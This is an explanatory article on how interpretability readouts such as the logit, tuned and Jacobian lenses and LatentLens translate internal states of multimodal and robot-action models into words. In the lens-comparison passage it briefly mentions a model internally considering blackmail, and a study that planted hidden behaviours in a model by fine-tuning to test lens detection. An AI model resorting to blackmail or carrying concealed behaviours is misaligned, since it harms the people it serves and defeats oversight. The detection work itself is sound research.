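# Reading image, audio and action representations through a language model's vocabulary: what is lost and what can be named

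## How images, sounds and robot actions enter a language model

A multimodal language model takes in something besides text, usually images or sound, and some also control robot arms. The model represents all of this as long lists of numbers, just as it does words. Because the form is shared, researchers can try to interpret the numbers for a piece of a photograph with little computation, by finding the words whose own numbers match them best. Methods of this kind, called word readouts, come from research on text-only models. Whether a readout means the same thing for an image or a sound depends on how such inputs enter the model and how training changes the way the model represents them.

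### Words in, words out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and the open models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have about 262,000. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In the largest GPT-2 model, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

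The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that GPT-2. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the step at layer l, for one position in the sequence, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h is the state at that position. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and f comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. In these models, attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the tenth position can draw on the first nine but not on the eleventh.

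The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available unless a later layer cancels it. They also found that in large models the embeddings and their counterparts at the output mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Layers can use the remaining dimensions to pass information to one another, and that information need not correspond to a word.

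After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final state into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. Each token has its own row in W_U, and its score is the inner product of that row with the state, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Unembedding is trained to predict the next token, not to reverse the embedding. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, so the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding. Such a model learns which tokens tend to follow which, so given "Barack", it should favour "Obama". This makes unembedding awkward to use for describing a patch of an image.

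### One image patch, from pixels to output

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a cat and a question about it. LLaVA-1.5 is a popular open vision-language model that Neo and colleagues analyze. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, one of which contains the cat's left ear.

The patches first go to a vision encoder, a separate network that produces one vector per patch. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. Each patch can attend to the patches before and after it, so the ear's vector can already carry information about the face and the sofa, and its position in the grid doesn't exactly indicate what it represents.

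A small network, the connector (also "projector" or "adapter"), then maps each of these vectors into the space of the language model's embeddings. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give the general recipe: p = proj(v), where v is the encoder's vector for a patch and proj is usually a single linear map, a shallow feed-forward network (an MLP) or an attention module. The result, p, is a visual token. The language model receives the visual tokens and the embeddings of the question as one sequence:

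[p₁, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, e_T]

From here on, the model processes the ear like a word, with the same layers adding to its residual stream. The question comes later in the sequence, so attention at the text positions can retrieve information from the ear's position. The model then produces the answer through W_U at the last text position. The ear's final state also yields logits, but the model doesn't use them to generate text.

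The term "visual token" is slightly misleading. A text token's embedding comes from a finite table, but *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out that the connector's output can be anywhere in the embedding space. Neo and colleagues describe visual tokens as soft prompts, which are vectors that work as input without corresponding to any vocabulary entry.

Krojer and colleagues paired each of three frozen vision encoders with each of three frozen language models and trained only the connector, a three-layer MLP. An automated judge gave the nine models' captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for an off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL. Models with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, scored 4.4, while those with CLIP or the similar SigLIP scored 6.8. The DINOv2 models still wrote captions, so a frozen language model can make some use of vectors from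 an encoder trained without text.

Sound usually enters the model the same way. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. An encoder, either a speech recogniser such as Whisper or a network trained on unlabelled recordings, turns the sound into vectors, and a lightweight connector passes them to the language model as audio tokens.

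### What training rewards

In the usual set-up, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(next text token | image, text so far)

and the sum runs over the tokens of the caption or answer only. The position of the ear has no target. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-SFT*, put it this way: visual tokens receive only implicit optimisation, as context for the text. If the ear's vector resembled no word whatever, and the text positions could still extract "cat" from it, the loss would be just as low. Nothing in ordinary training requires a visual token to resemble a word. Where a resemblance does appear near the output, it is, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* stresses, a by-product of supervision on text.

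*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the same text-only loss also leads a model to favour the visual features that help it predict the next words, and often to discard others. Its comparison of LLaVA's internal states with the original encoder features provides some evidence for this.

Exceptions are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues take images of documents, label a patch with the printed word it contains, and apply the ordinary next-token loss at that position. Their labels cover 7 to 31 percent of the visual tokens, depending on the dataset. Other methods train the model to predict the next visual token or reconstruct the pixels, and *VIVAS* (2026) adds visual supervision to pre-training. In a model like *DV-SFT*'s, a word that appears at a patch is weaker evidence that such words arise spontaneously, because the model was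 trained to produce words there.

### Models without an encoder

Some recent models drop the separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch contains 6,912 numbers. One matrix multiplication, with some position information and normalisation, turns these into a vector of 3,840 numbers. Google DeepMind says this module has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder it replaces. Audio processing is even simpler. A linear map sends each 40 milliseconds of sound, or 640 samples, straight into the embedding space, so a second of speech becomes 25 audio tokens.

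Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says that the language model takes over the encoder's work. To find where this happens, Harwath and colleagues kept a recording fixed, swapped the text and picture that accompanied it, and measured how much the states at the audio positions changed. In Gemma 4 12B, the states hardly changed through layer 12 of 48 and then gradually diverged. They conclude that the first quarter of the network behaves like a built-in encoder.

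Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because images receive different amounts of processing before the first layer. The cat's ear has passed through a vision network before it reaches the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, but through only one multiplication in Gemma 4 12B. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) removed fine detail from images and found that this disturbed the arrangement of states far more at layer 1 than at the last layer. When a word readout produces nonsense at an early layer, the state there may therefore represent something closer to edges and textures than to a cat that the readout failed to name.

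An older alternative, used in Chameleon and Emu3, converts an image into codes from a finite codebook and places them in the same stream as text. The codebook's entries are visual tokens rather than words.

### Two ways to output a movement

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model as one that generates actions from visual and linguistic inputs and builds on at least one large vision or language model. A camera image and a written instruction enter the model much as described above. The output must be handled differently, because a motor cannot execute the word "left".

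In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) represented robot actions with existing vocabulary entries. Each action consists of eight numbers: one to end the episode, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. They divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin a vocabulary entry, called an action token. One of their two base models already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so they used the token "128" for bin 128. The other had no such tokens, so they overwrote its 256 least frequent entries. RT-2 samples only from the action tokens when it controls a robot, but it can use the whole vocabulary when it answers an ordinary question about a picture.

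*OpenVLA* (2024), an open robot model built on the language model Llama 2, also overwrites existing tokens. Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 slots for new tokens, so OpenVLA replaces the last 256 entries of the vocabulary with action tokens. The bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, so a few outliers don't widen them. If that span were four centimetres for sideways motion, one bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. Training computes the loss only on action tokens.

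In these models, a row of W_U that used to score a rare text fragment now scores a small displacement, but the tokenizer may still print the old fragment when someone reads the model through its vocabulary. The same 256 tokens also encode every action dimension, so one token means a sideways shift in one slot and a rotation in another. Zhong and colleagues use "action token" much more broadly, to include written plans, code and goal images. The narrower sense, a vocabulary entry reassigned to a small range of movement, is the one relevant to word readouts.

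More recent robot models often bypass the vocabulary, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) takes a model named π0 as the reference design. Its vision-language backbone processes the image and the instruction, and a separate, smaller network, the action expert, attends to the backbone's states and produces a series of movements as real numbers. The expert learns by flow matching. Take a demonstrated series of movements A and random noise ε of the same shape, and mix them:

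A(τ) = τA + (1−τ)ε

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstration at τ = 1. For mixtures in between, the expert learns the direction from the noise towards the movement. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows those directions in steps. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) also describes a simpler version, OFT, in which a small added module predicts the numbers directly.

*X-Tokenizer* (2026) describes the engineering tradeoff between discrete and continuous actions. Discrete tokens keep the interface of language training, but they need long sequences and lose precision to rounding. Continuous modules control the robot smoothly, but their training objective is further from language. The difference is sharper for interpretation, because OpenVLA has a row in W_U for each small movement, while π0's movements never pass through W_U. Ranking the vocabulary can still describe the states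 of π0's backbone, but training hasn't tied any entry in that ranking to what the arm does next.

### The logit lens and the linear probe

The simplest word readout dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, took states from the middle of GPT-2 and treated each one as if it were the last. For a state h at any layer, the logit lens is

softmax(W_U norm(h))

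where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its unembedding. Every part of the formula already belongs to the model, so there is nothing to train. At the final layer it gives the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer it gives the prediction that would result if the remaining layers added nothing. After the words "model with 175", for instance, GPT-2's intermediate states favoured "million", though the final output was a comma.

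Nostalgebraist explains the lens's success by noting that each layer adds a little to a shared vector, so a state halfway up tends to use the same coordinates as the state at the top. However, a model could rotate its coordinates at every layer and still compute the same function, in which case the lens would print gibberish. *interpreting GPT* warns that the method shows only some of what is present. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens fails on the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B at every layer before the 21st.

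To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses a property, collects labelled examples, fits a simple classifier Wh + b to the states and tests it on examples not used in the fitting. Ogata and Nakashima did this for 31 concepts, including cow and siren, with 40 images per concept. They averaged the states of each image's visual tokens and fitted a separate probe at every layer. Guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time. In Gemma 4 12B, the probe scored 8.4 percent on the input vectors and 95.5 percent at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, it scored 94.2 percent before the first layer had run.

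Krojer and colleagues note that the logit lens is in effect a linear probe that uses W_U instead of fitted weights, so it needs no labels. Its results are limited to vocabulary entries. A fitted probe can detect a direction that no word's row in W_U points along, but it can test only for properties that someone has labeled.

Suppose that the logit lens, at some middle layer of LLaVA-1.5, ranks "cat" first at the position of the ear. At a text position, this would mean that if the model stopped at that layer, its top prediction for the next token would be "cat". At the ear, the next position holds another patch. Ordinary training never scored a prediction there, and the connector was free to place the patch's vector anywhere. The ranking shows only that, of all the rows in W_U, the row for "cat" has the largest inner product with this state. It remains unclear what the label "cat" tells us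 about the state.

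## The methods that turn an internal state into words

Several readouts could return "cat" for the state at the cat's ear, and the word would mean something different each time, because each method compares the state with different vectors. Krojer and colleagues describe the simplest readouts in a single scheme, and with a small extension the scheme also covers readouts that a researcher has to fit first. A word readout has four parts:

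- a description set, the list d₁, …, dₙ of everything it can return;
- a reference vector r_j for each description;
- a similarity function f, which gives each description a score s_j = f(h, r_j) for the state h;
- a cut-off k, so that only the k descriptions with the highest scores appear.

Krojer and colleagues use k = 5. The cut-off depends only on rank, so a readout returns five words even for a state that resembles none of them. The five words can also be near-duplicates, since "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" may be separate vocabulary entries with similar vectors.

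Each method below uses one of two similarity functions. The inner product h·r_j grows with the length of the reference vector r_j, so it can rank a long reference vector above one closer in direction to h. Cosine similarity, h·r_j / (|h||r_j|), divides out both lengths and measures only the angle. The length of h affects neither ranking, because doubling h doubles every inner product. This is convenient for images, because in the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the vectors for visual tokens were longer than those for text tokens, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. The length of h does affect the ranking when a method adds a constant vector to h, as the tuned lens does.

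### The embedding lens

The embedding lens uses the vocabulary as its description set and the rows of the input embedding matrix as its reference vectors. It scores them by cosine similarity and has no parameters to fit. For a text token at the input, the result is trivial because the token's vector is one of the rows. For a visual token, the top word is the one whose input embedding is most similar to the token's vector. This comparison is natural because the connector has to output vectors in the same space as the word embeddings.

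At deeper layers, the method relies on states keeping the same coordinates as the input word vectors. In Krojer and colleagues' models, the cosine similarity between a text token's state and its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. The assumption therefore holds better for images than for text, at least when the language model is frozen. These similarities don't show whether a visual token starts out near the right word.

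### The logit lens, and why it drifts

The logit lens keeps the vocabulary but takes its reference vectors from the rows of W_U and scores them by inner product with the normalised state. It treats the later layers' contribution as zero, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues examine the consequences in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. If that contribution isn't zero on average, a state without it may differ from the states the unembedding normally receives. The coordinates also drift, because how the dimensions vary together changes gradually from layer to layer and often sharply at the last one. A few dimensions with very high variance, present only at some layers, can distort the result further.

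In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically gave some vocabulary entries too much probability. Averaged over a dataset, its distribution differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top entry was often the word the model had just read. So even on text, the top entry isn't always a candidate for the next word.

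*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, gives an example where the logit lens produces relevant words only in late layers. Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, was given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Starting at layer 15, the lens first produced continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

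### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for drift with one learned affine map per layer:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer, and the vector b_l represents what later layers add on average. Ignoring the constant and the normalisation, the scheme's reference vectors are the rows of W_U A_l, so they differ from layer to layer.

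To fit the maps, Belrose and colleagues run the model on ordinary text and minimise the difference between the lens's distribution q_l and the distribution p that the model itself produces at the end:

loss = KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q_l(v))

The sum runs over all vocabulary entries v. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Each A_l starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens is a logit lens before training. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 65 million tokens in all.

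The resulting lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens, with far less bias. A lens fitted on LLaMA 13B also transferred to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence on one text corpus and no significant loss on another.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on directions that affect the model's output. In Pythia 410M, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens's output, erased each from the model's states, and measured how much the model's output changed. The directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens isn't exploiting signals the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show that the word a lens prints for a direction describes what that direction represents at the layer being read.

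### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found this gap on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step. To answer "red" to one prompt, the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

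This follows from the loss. Suppose a middle layer represents Mars strongly and carries only weak signs that the answer will be "red", and that the final distribution gives "red" a probability of 0.9. If the lens reflects the state faithfully and gives "red" only 0.01, the "red" term of the loss is about 5.8 bits. If it turns the weak signs into a probability of 0.8, the term falls to about 0.15 bits. Giving probability to "Mars" doesn't reduce the loss, because the model isn't about to output "Mars". Training therefore pushes A_l and b_l to amplify anything that correlates with the eventual output and to suppress an intermediate that doesn't resemble it.

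Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the linear part of the tuned lens was almost the identity. When they removed the constant b_l, the tuned lens's readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage at those layers came from the constant alone. Because that constant is the same for every input, a lens can improve its average prediction without extracting more information from the state.

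None of this is a problem if the aim is to follow the model's prediction as it forms. But a researcher who wants to know what a state currently represents gets an answer about what the model will output next.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues start from the effect of a state on the output instead of its correlation with the output. Take a state h at layer l and position t, and change it by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, reaches later positions as well. To a first approximation, the final state at position t′ changes by

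(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the final state responds to each number in the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt, since the same direction may serve different purposes in different sentences. The Jacobian lens uses the average:

J_l = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

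The standard fit uses 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, about 1/500 of the text the tuned lens needs, although each sequence requires one backward pass per output dimension. Each model needs its own lens, but Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

A toy model with two dimensions shows what J_l contributes. The row of W_U for "the" is (1, 0) and the row for "cat" is (0, 1). The later layers multiply the first component of the state by three and add the result to the second, so a state of (1, 0) becomes (1, 3) and the model outputs "cat". The logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "cat" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first maps the state to (1, 3), so it ranks "cat" highest. This is equivalent to comparing the original state with (3, 1), the row of W_U J_l for "cat", instead of (0, 1).

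The Jacobian lens's top word is one that the state tends to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts, so it needn't be a plausible next word. In the spider example from *J-Space*, the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything relevant. At layer 25, its top words were "legs" and "claws".

#### What the average keeps

An average of Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. If a direction promotes "cat" in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of length one, they show that

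|J_l v| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, as it might for a document's topic but would not for a word's part of speech. ρ_c is high if the effect is the same in different contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with large, steady and context-independent effects. In four open models, its leading directions scored higher on these measures than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction can rank high and still account for almost none of the variation in the states.

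Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the average in terms of linear prediction. If the states at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution, J_l would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of future final states from the present one. The Jacobian lens would then be closer to the tuned lens than the contrast between cause and correlation suggests, and the two would differ mainly in what they predict. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, with a few enormous outliers. Yan and colleagues treat the departure from a Gaussian distribution as an error term. In Qwen3-8B, both this error and the error from treating the later layers as linear grew with distance from the output, which fits the poor readouts that Gurnee and colleagues report for roughly the first third of a network.

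Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. Many of these pairs have t′ equal or close to t, and others involve a few influential positions. So although the definition covers all later outputs, the lens gives more weight to what the model outputs almost immediately. Keeping only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

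### How the lenses compare on text

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known but unspoken intermediate concepts, such as the middle step of a factual question or of an arithmetic problem. For each lens, they measured how often the concept appeared among the top k words at any layer, for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual chains and word associations and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

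The order reversed when the task was predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tests of intermediates deliberately excluded any concept that was also the output, so they measure precisely what the tuned lens learns to leave out. They are a fair test for finding hidden steps, but they don't show that the Jacobian lens is a better readout for every purpose.

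On the factual chains, Gurnee and colleagues then erased each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the states. Erasing the Jacobian lens's direction disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes further and describes the logit and tuned lenses as largely useless for interventions. But erasing their directions still had about half the effect of erasing the Jacobian lens's, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens very useful in practice.

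How much the choice of lens matters depends on the layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful words in the first third of the network. Between about 38 and 58 percent of the network's depth, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. From about 62 percent, the two lenses converged, and in the last few layers all three showed the next token.

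Independent results on an open model are more mixed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning, extracted the main directions in which the weights had changed, and checked how high each lens ranked a word that named the behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also promoted the same unrelated words at many of them. A refined version, the J++-lens, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately within eight clusters of similar states and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediates, so unlike the original it needs labelled tasks. These tests decode changes in weights rather than a single state.

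### Words before and words at a position

All four lenses so far return single vocabulary entries, so when a model was considering blackmail, the Jacobian lens could show only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues' "template lens" replaces the vocabulary with about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, a model writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The word's reference vector is the average state at the end of those passages, minus the average for all words and corrected for dimensions that vary together. In the blackmail example, the template lens returned "blackmail". A match means that the model's state resembles its states when it is about to produce the word.

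LatentLens also takes its reference vectors from real states, but it stores the state at the word itself. Krojer and colleagues build the collection in three steps:

1. They run the language model on 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated images.
2. They store the state at each word for eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and the last two before the output. To save space, they keep at most 20 states per vocabulary entry at each layer.
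3. They compare a visual token's state with all stored states by cosine similarity and return the closest five, each with its phrase.

A result might be the word "clocks" in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored state reflects only the words up to and including "clocks", because attention in these models doesn't use later positions. If the tokenizer splits a word, as it splits "belfry" into three pieces, the researcher can recover the whole word from the phrase.

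LatentLens searches stored text states from eight layers, and the closest match can come from a different layer than the state under study. A state at layer 3, for example, can therefore be matched without using the coordinates of the input or the output, as long as it resembles text at one of the stored layers. For visual tokens at the input, the closest text states usually came from layers well inside the network, such as 8 or 16. This helps explain why LatentLens finds suitable words for many more image patches than the embedding or logit lens does.

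In an image of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" for a patch where the logit lens returned "es" or "potato". The logit lens gave possible continuations of the word at the patch, since "es" completes "couches" and "potato" follows "couch" in a common phrase. LatentLens gave the word itself, which is more useful for describing what the patch contains. The word doesn't indicate what the model will do with the patch, which Krojer and colleagues say they did not study.

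Cosine similarity can also produce misleading matches. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that in some models a few stored states were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They removed these "hubs" by rescaling visual and text states separately so that each dimension had the same mean and spread in both groups. Without rescaling, the cosine similarity between an image state and a text state can therefore reflect a general difference between the two groups more than the content of either state.

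### What a lens fitted on text does with images and sound

The embedding and logit lenses are not fitted, but their reference vectors come from matrices that were trained to process words. The tuned and Jacobian lenses also depend on text in a second way, because their maps summarise how the model's internal states behave when it processes text.

The difference in length is a problem for the tuned lens because its constant b_l is sized for text states. Added to a visual token that is a hundred times longer, b_l hardly changes the direction, so the lens would lose almost all of the correction it makes in early layers. Fitting the lens on images avoids this mismatch, but the lens still learns to predict the model's final distribution at the same position, and ordinary training never gave the model anything to predict at image patches.

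Belrose and colleagues thought the tuned lens would probably extend beyond language. Krojer and colleagues tried it on images, fitting tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens for four pairs of language model and vision encoder. The tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens for one pair and worse for the other three. Four pairs is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the lens's training target carries little information about the image patch.

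The Jacobian lens is better suited to visual tokens in principle, because their role is to influence later text and the definition of J_l includes effects on later positions. However, the standard fit captures little of this influence. Effects at or near the same position make up much of the average, and for a patch in the middle of an image, the nearby positions hold other patches. The fitting sequences are also only 128 tokens long. In LLaVA-1.5, an image takes up 576 positions, so a patch near the top can be several hundred positions away from the answer, farther than any effect included in J_l. At Gemma 4 12B's rate of 25 audio tokens per second, 128 tokens cover about five seconds of speech.

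The average effect of a direction in text may also not match its effect in an image state. Ostrow and colleagues' analysis doesn't guarantee a match, since averages can differ from individual cases even within text. A lens for images would have to average over sequences that contain images. It would preferably include only effects on later positions, a variant that Gurnee and colleagues tried on text. With a lens fitted on text alone, a reading of "cat" at the ear means that the vector there would tend to make the model say "cat" if it acted as such vectors do in text.

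LatentLens doesn't use fitted maps, but its stored states also come only from text, and its description set is limited to what the captions mention. Captions of photographs describe visible things, such as a cat's ear, better than sounds, such as a cough, or actions, such as the turn of a robot's wrist. The other four methods use the vocabulary as their description set.

| Method | Reference vectors | Similarity | Fitted on | Assumption about layers | What the top word means |
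|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Rows of the input embedding matrix | Cosine | Nothing | States keep the input's coordinates | A word that enters the model with a similar vector |
| Logit lens | Rows of W_U | Inner product with the normalised state | Nothing | States already use the output's coordinates | The next word if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned lens | Rows of W_U, after the map A_l h + b_l | Inner product with the normalised result | About 65 million text tokens and the model's own final predictions | One affine map per layer leads to the output's coordinates | The next word the model will probably predict |
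| Jacobian lens | Rows of W_U J_l | Inner product, apart from normalisation | 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens | Later layers have a roughly linear effect that is similar across contexts | A word the state tends to make the model say, now or later |
| LatentLens | Stored states of words in 2.99 million captions | Cosine | Nothing, but it needs the stored captions | The state resembles text at one of eight stored layers | A word that puts the model in a similar state when it reads a caption |

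## Where a list of words loses or distorts what a state contains

Every readout in the previous section scores its whole description set but prints only a handful of words. Suppose the five words printed for the cat's ear don't mention the ear's angle. Either the vocabulary cannot express the angle, and the readout needs a different description set, or the scores do depend on the angle but the affected words rank too low to appear. In the second case, the readout has already computed the scores for those words, and a longer list would include them.

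### What the full set of scores contains

In Gemma 4 12B, W_U turns the 3,840 numbers of a state into about 262,000 scores. Each score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and anyone with the model's weights knows the weighting. The scores therefore give far more equations than unknowns, so only one state could have produced them unless some direction is orthogonal to every row of W_U.

The same counting applies to the Jacobian lens. It has more reference vectors than the state has dimensions, so the vectors may span the entire residual stream, as Gurnee and colleagues note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If they do, weighted sums of them could reproduce any state. But many different sums reproduce the same state, and most of them involve thousands of words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for sums of at most about 25 words, which leave most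 of a state's variation unexplained.

The softmax doesn't change this much. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that a model's output probabilities determine its final state up to a linear transformation. The softmax discards the overall level of the scores but keeps the differences between them. For two tokens i and j, with rows w_i and w_j in W_U,

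log p(i) − log p(j) = (w_i − w_j) · h

where h is the final state after normalisation. If h has D dimensions, the log-probabilities of D + 1 tokens provide D equations of this kind. Nazir and colleagues work from outside the model, without access to W_U, so they recover h multiplied by an unknown matrix. A researcher who has W_U can solve for h itself. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has 100,277 tokens, they put the number of log-probabilities needed at about 4,600. The equations have to be independent, and some tokens have nearly dependent vectors, so in practice they used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens.

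The logit lens applies the same operations to a state from a middle layer, so the same equations hold there. In this sense, the vocabulary can mostly express a state. But nobody can read 262,000 scores as a description, and solving the equations only returns the numbers the researcher started with.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has three coordinates: how strongly the patch represents a cat, how strongly it represents a dog, and how far the ear tilts, with positive values for a left tilt. The vocabulary has four tokens, which the readout scores by inner product. Two patches show the same cat with its ear tilted in opposite directions.

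| Token | Vector (cat, dog, tilt) | Score for patch A: (3, 1, 2) | Score for patch B: (3, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| left | (0.1, 0, 0.2) | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The top three words are "cat", "the" and "dog" for both patches, with identical scores, so the lists suggest that the patches are the same. Yet the full set of scores determines the tilt exactly:

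tilt = (left − 0.1 × cat) / 0.2

This gives (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 2 for patch A and (−0.1 − 0.3) / 0.2 = −2 for patch B.

Printing a fourth word wouldn't help, because "left" ranks last for both patches and differs only in its score. With these values for cat and dog, "left" would enter the top three only at a tilt above 3.5 and reach first place only above 13.5. Its score alone doesn't determine the tilt either. A patch with a cat value of 7 and no tilt would also give "left" a score of 0.7, so the formula has to subtract the cat's contribution.

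The token "the" shows another limit of rankings. Its vector lies halfway between those of "cat" and "dog", so its score is always the average of theirs and can never exceed both. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains that real vocabularies may contain such tokens, which the model can't output. If a token's vector lies in the convex hull of the others, meaning that it is a weighted average of them, some other token always has a higher probability. A logit lens that printed only the top word could therefore never return that token, whatever the state contained.

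The example also shows why Nazir and colleagues needed spare tokens. Adding (1, 1, 4.5) to either state raises all four scores by 1, so the softmax returns the same probabilities. In this tiny vocabulary, the tilt can therefore be recovered from the scores but not from the probabilities. A fifth token, "right" at (0.1, 0, −0.2), would solve the problem, because the same addition would lower its score by 0.8 and so change the probabilities.

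### What normalisation and weak directions remove

Normalisation divides the state by its overall size, so (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) produce the same scores. In some models it also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes one more direction. This loses little out of several thousand dimensions, but it hides the difference in length between visual and text tokens from a ranking of words. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found a substantial difference in all the multimodal models it analysed, even after the connector. It predicts that visual and text states change at different rates, because a long vector turns less when a layer adds to it.

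More of the loss comes from directions that W_U barely amplifies. In the worked example, a unit of tilt moves only one score, by 0.2. A unit of cat moves three scores, by 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which is more than five times as much in total length. For a real W_U, a singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the state in this way:

W_U = Σ σ_i a_i v_iᵀ

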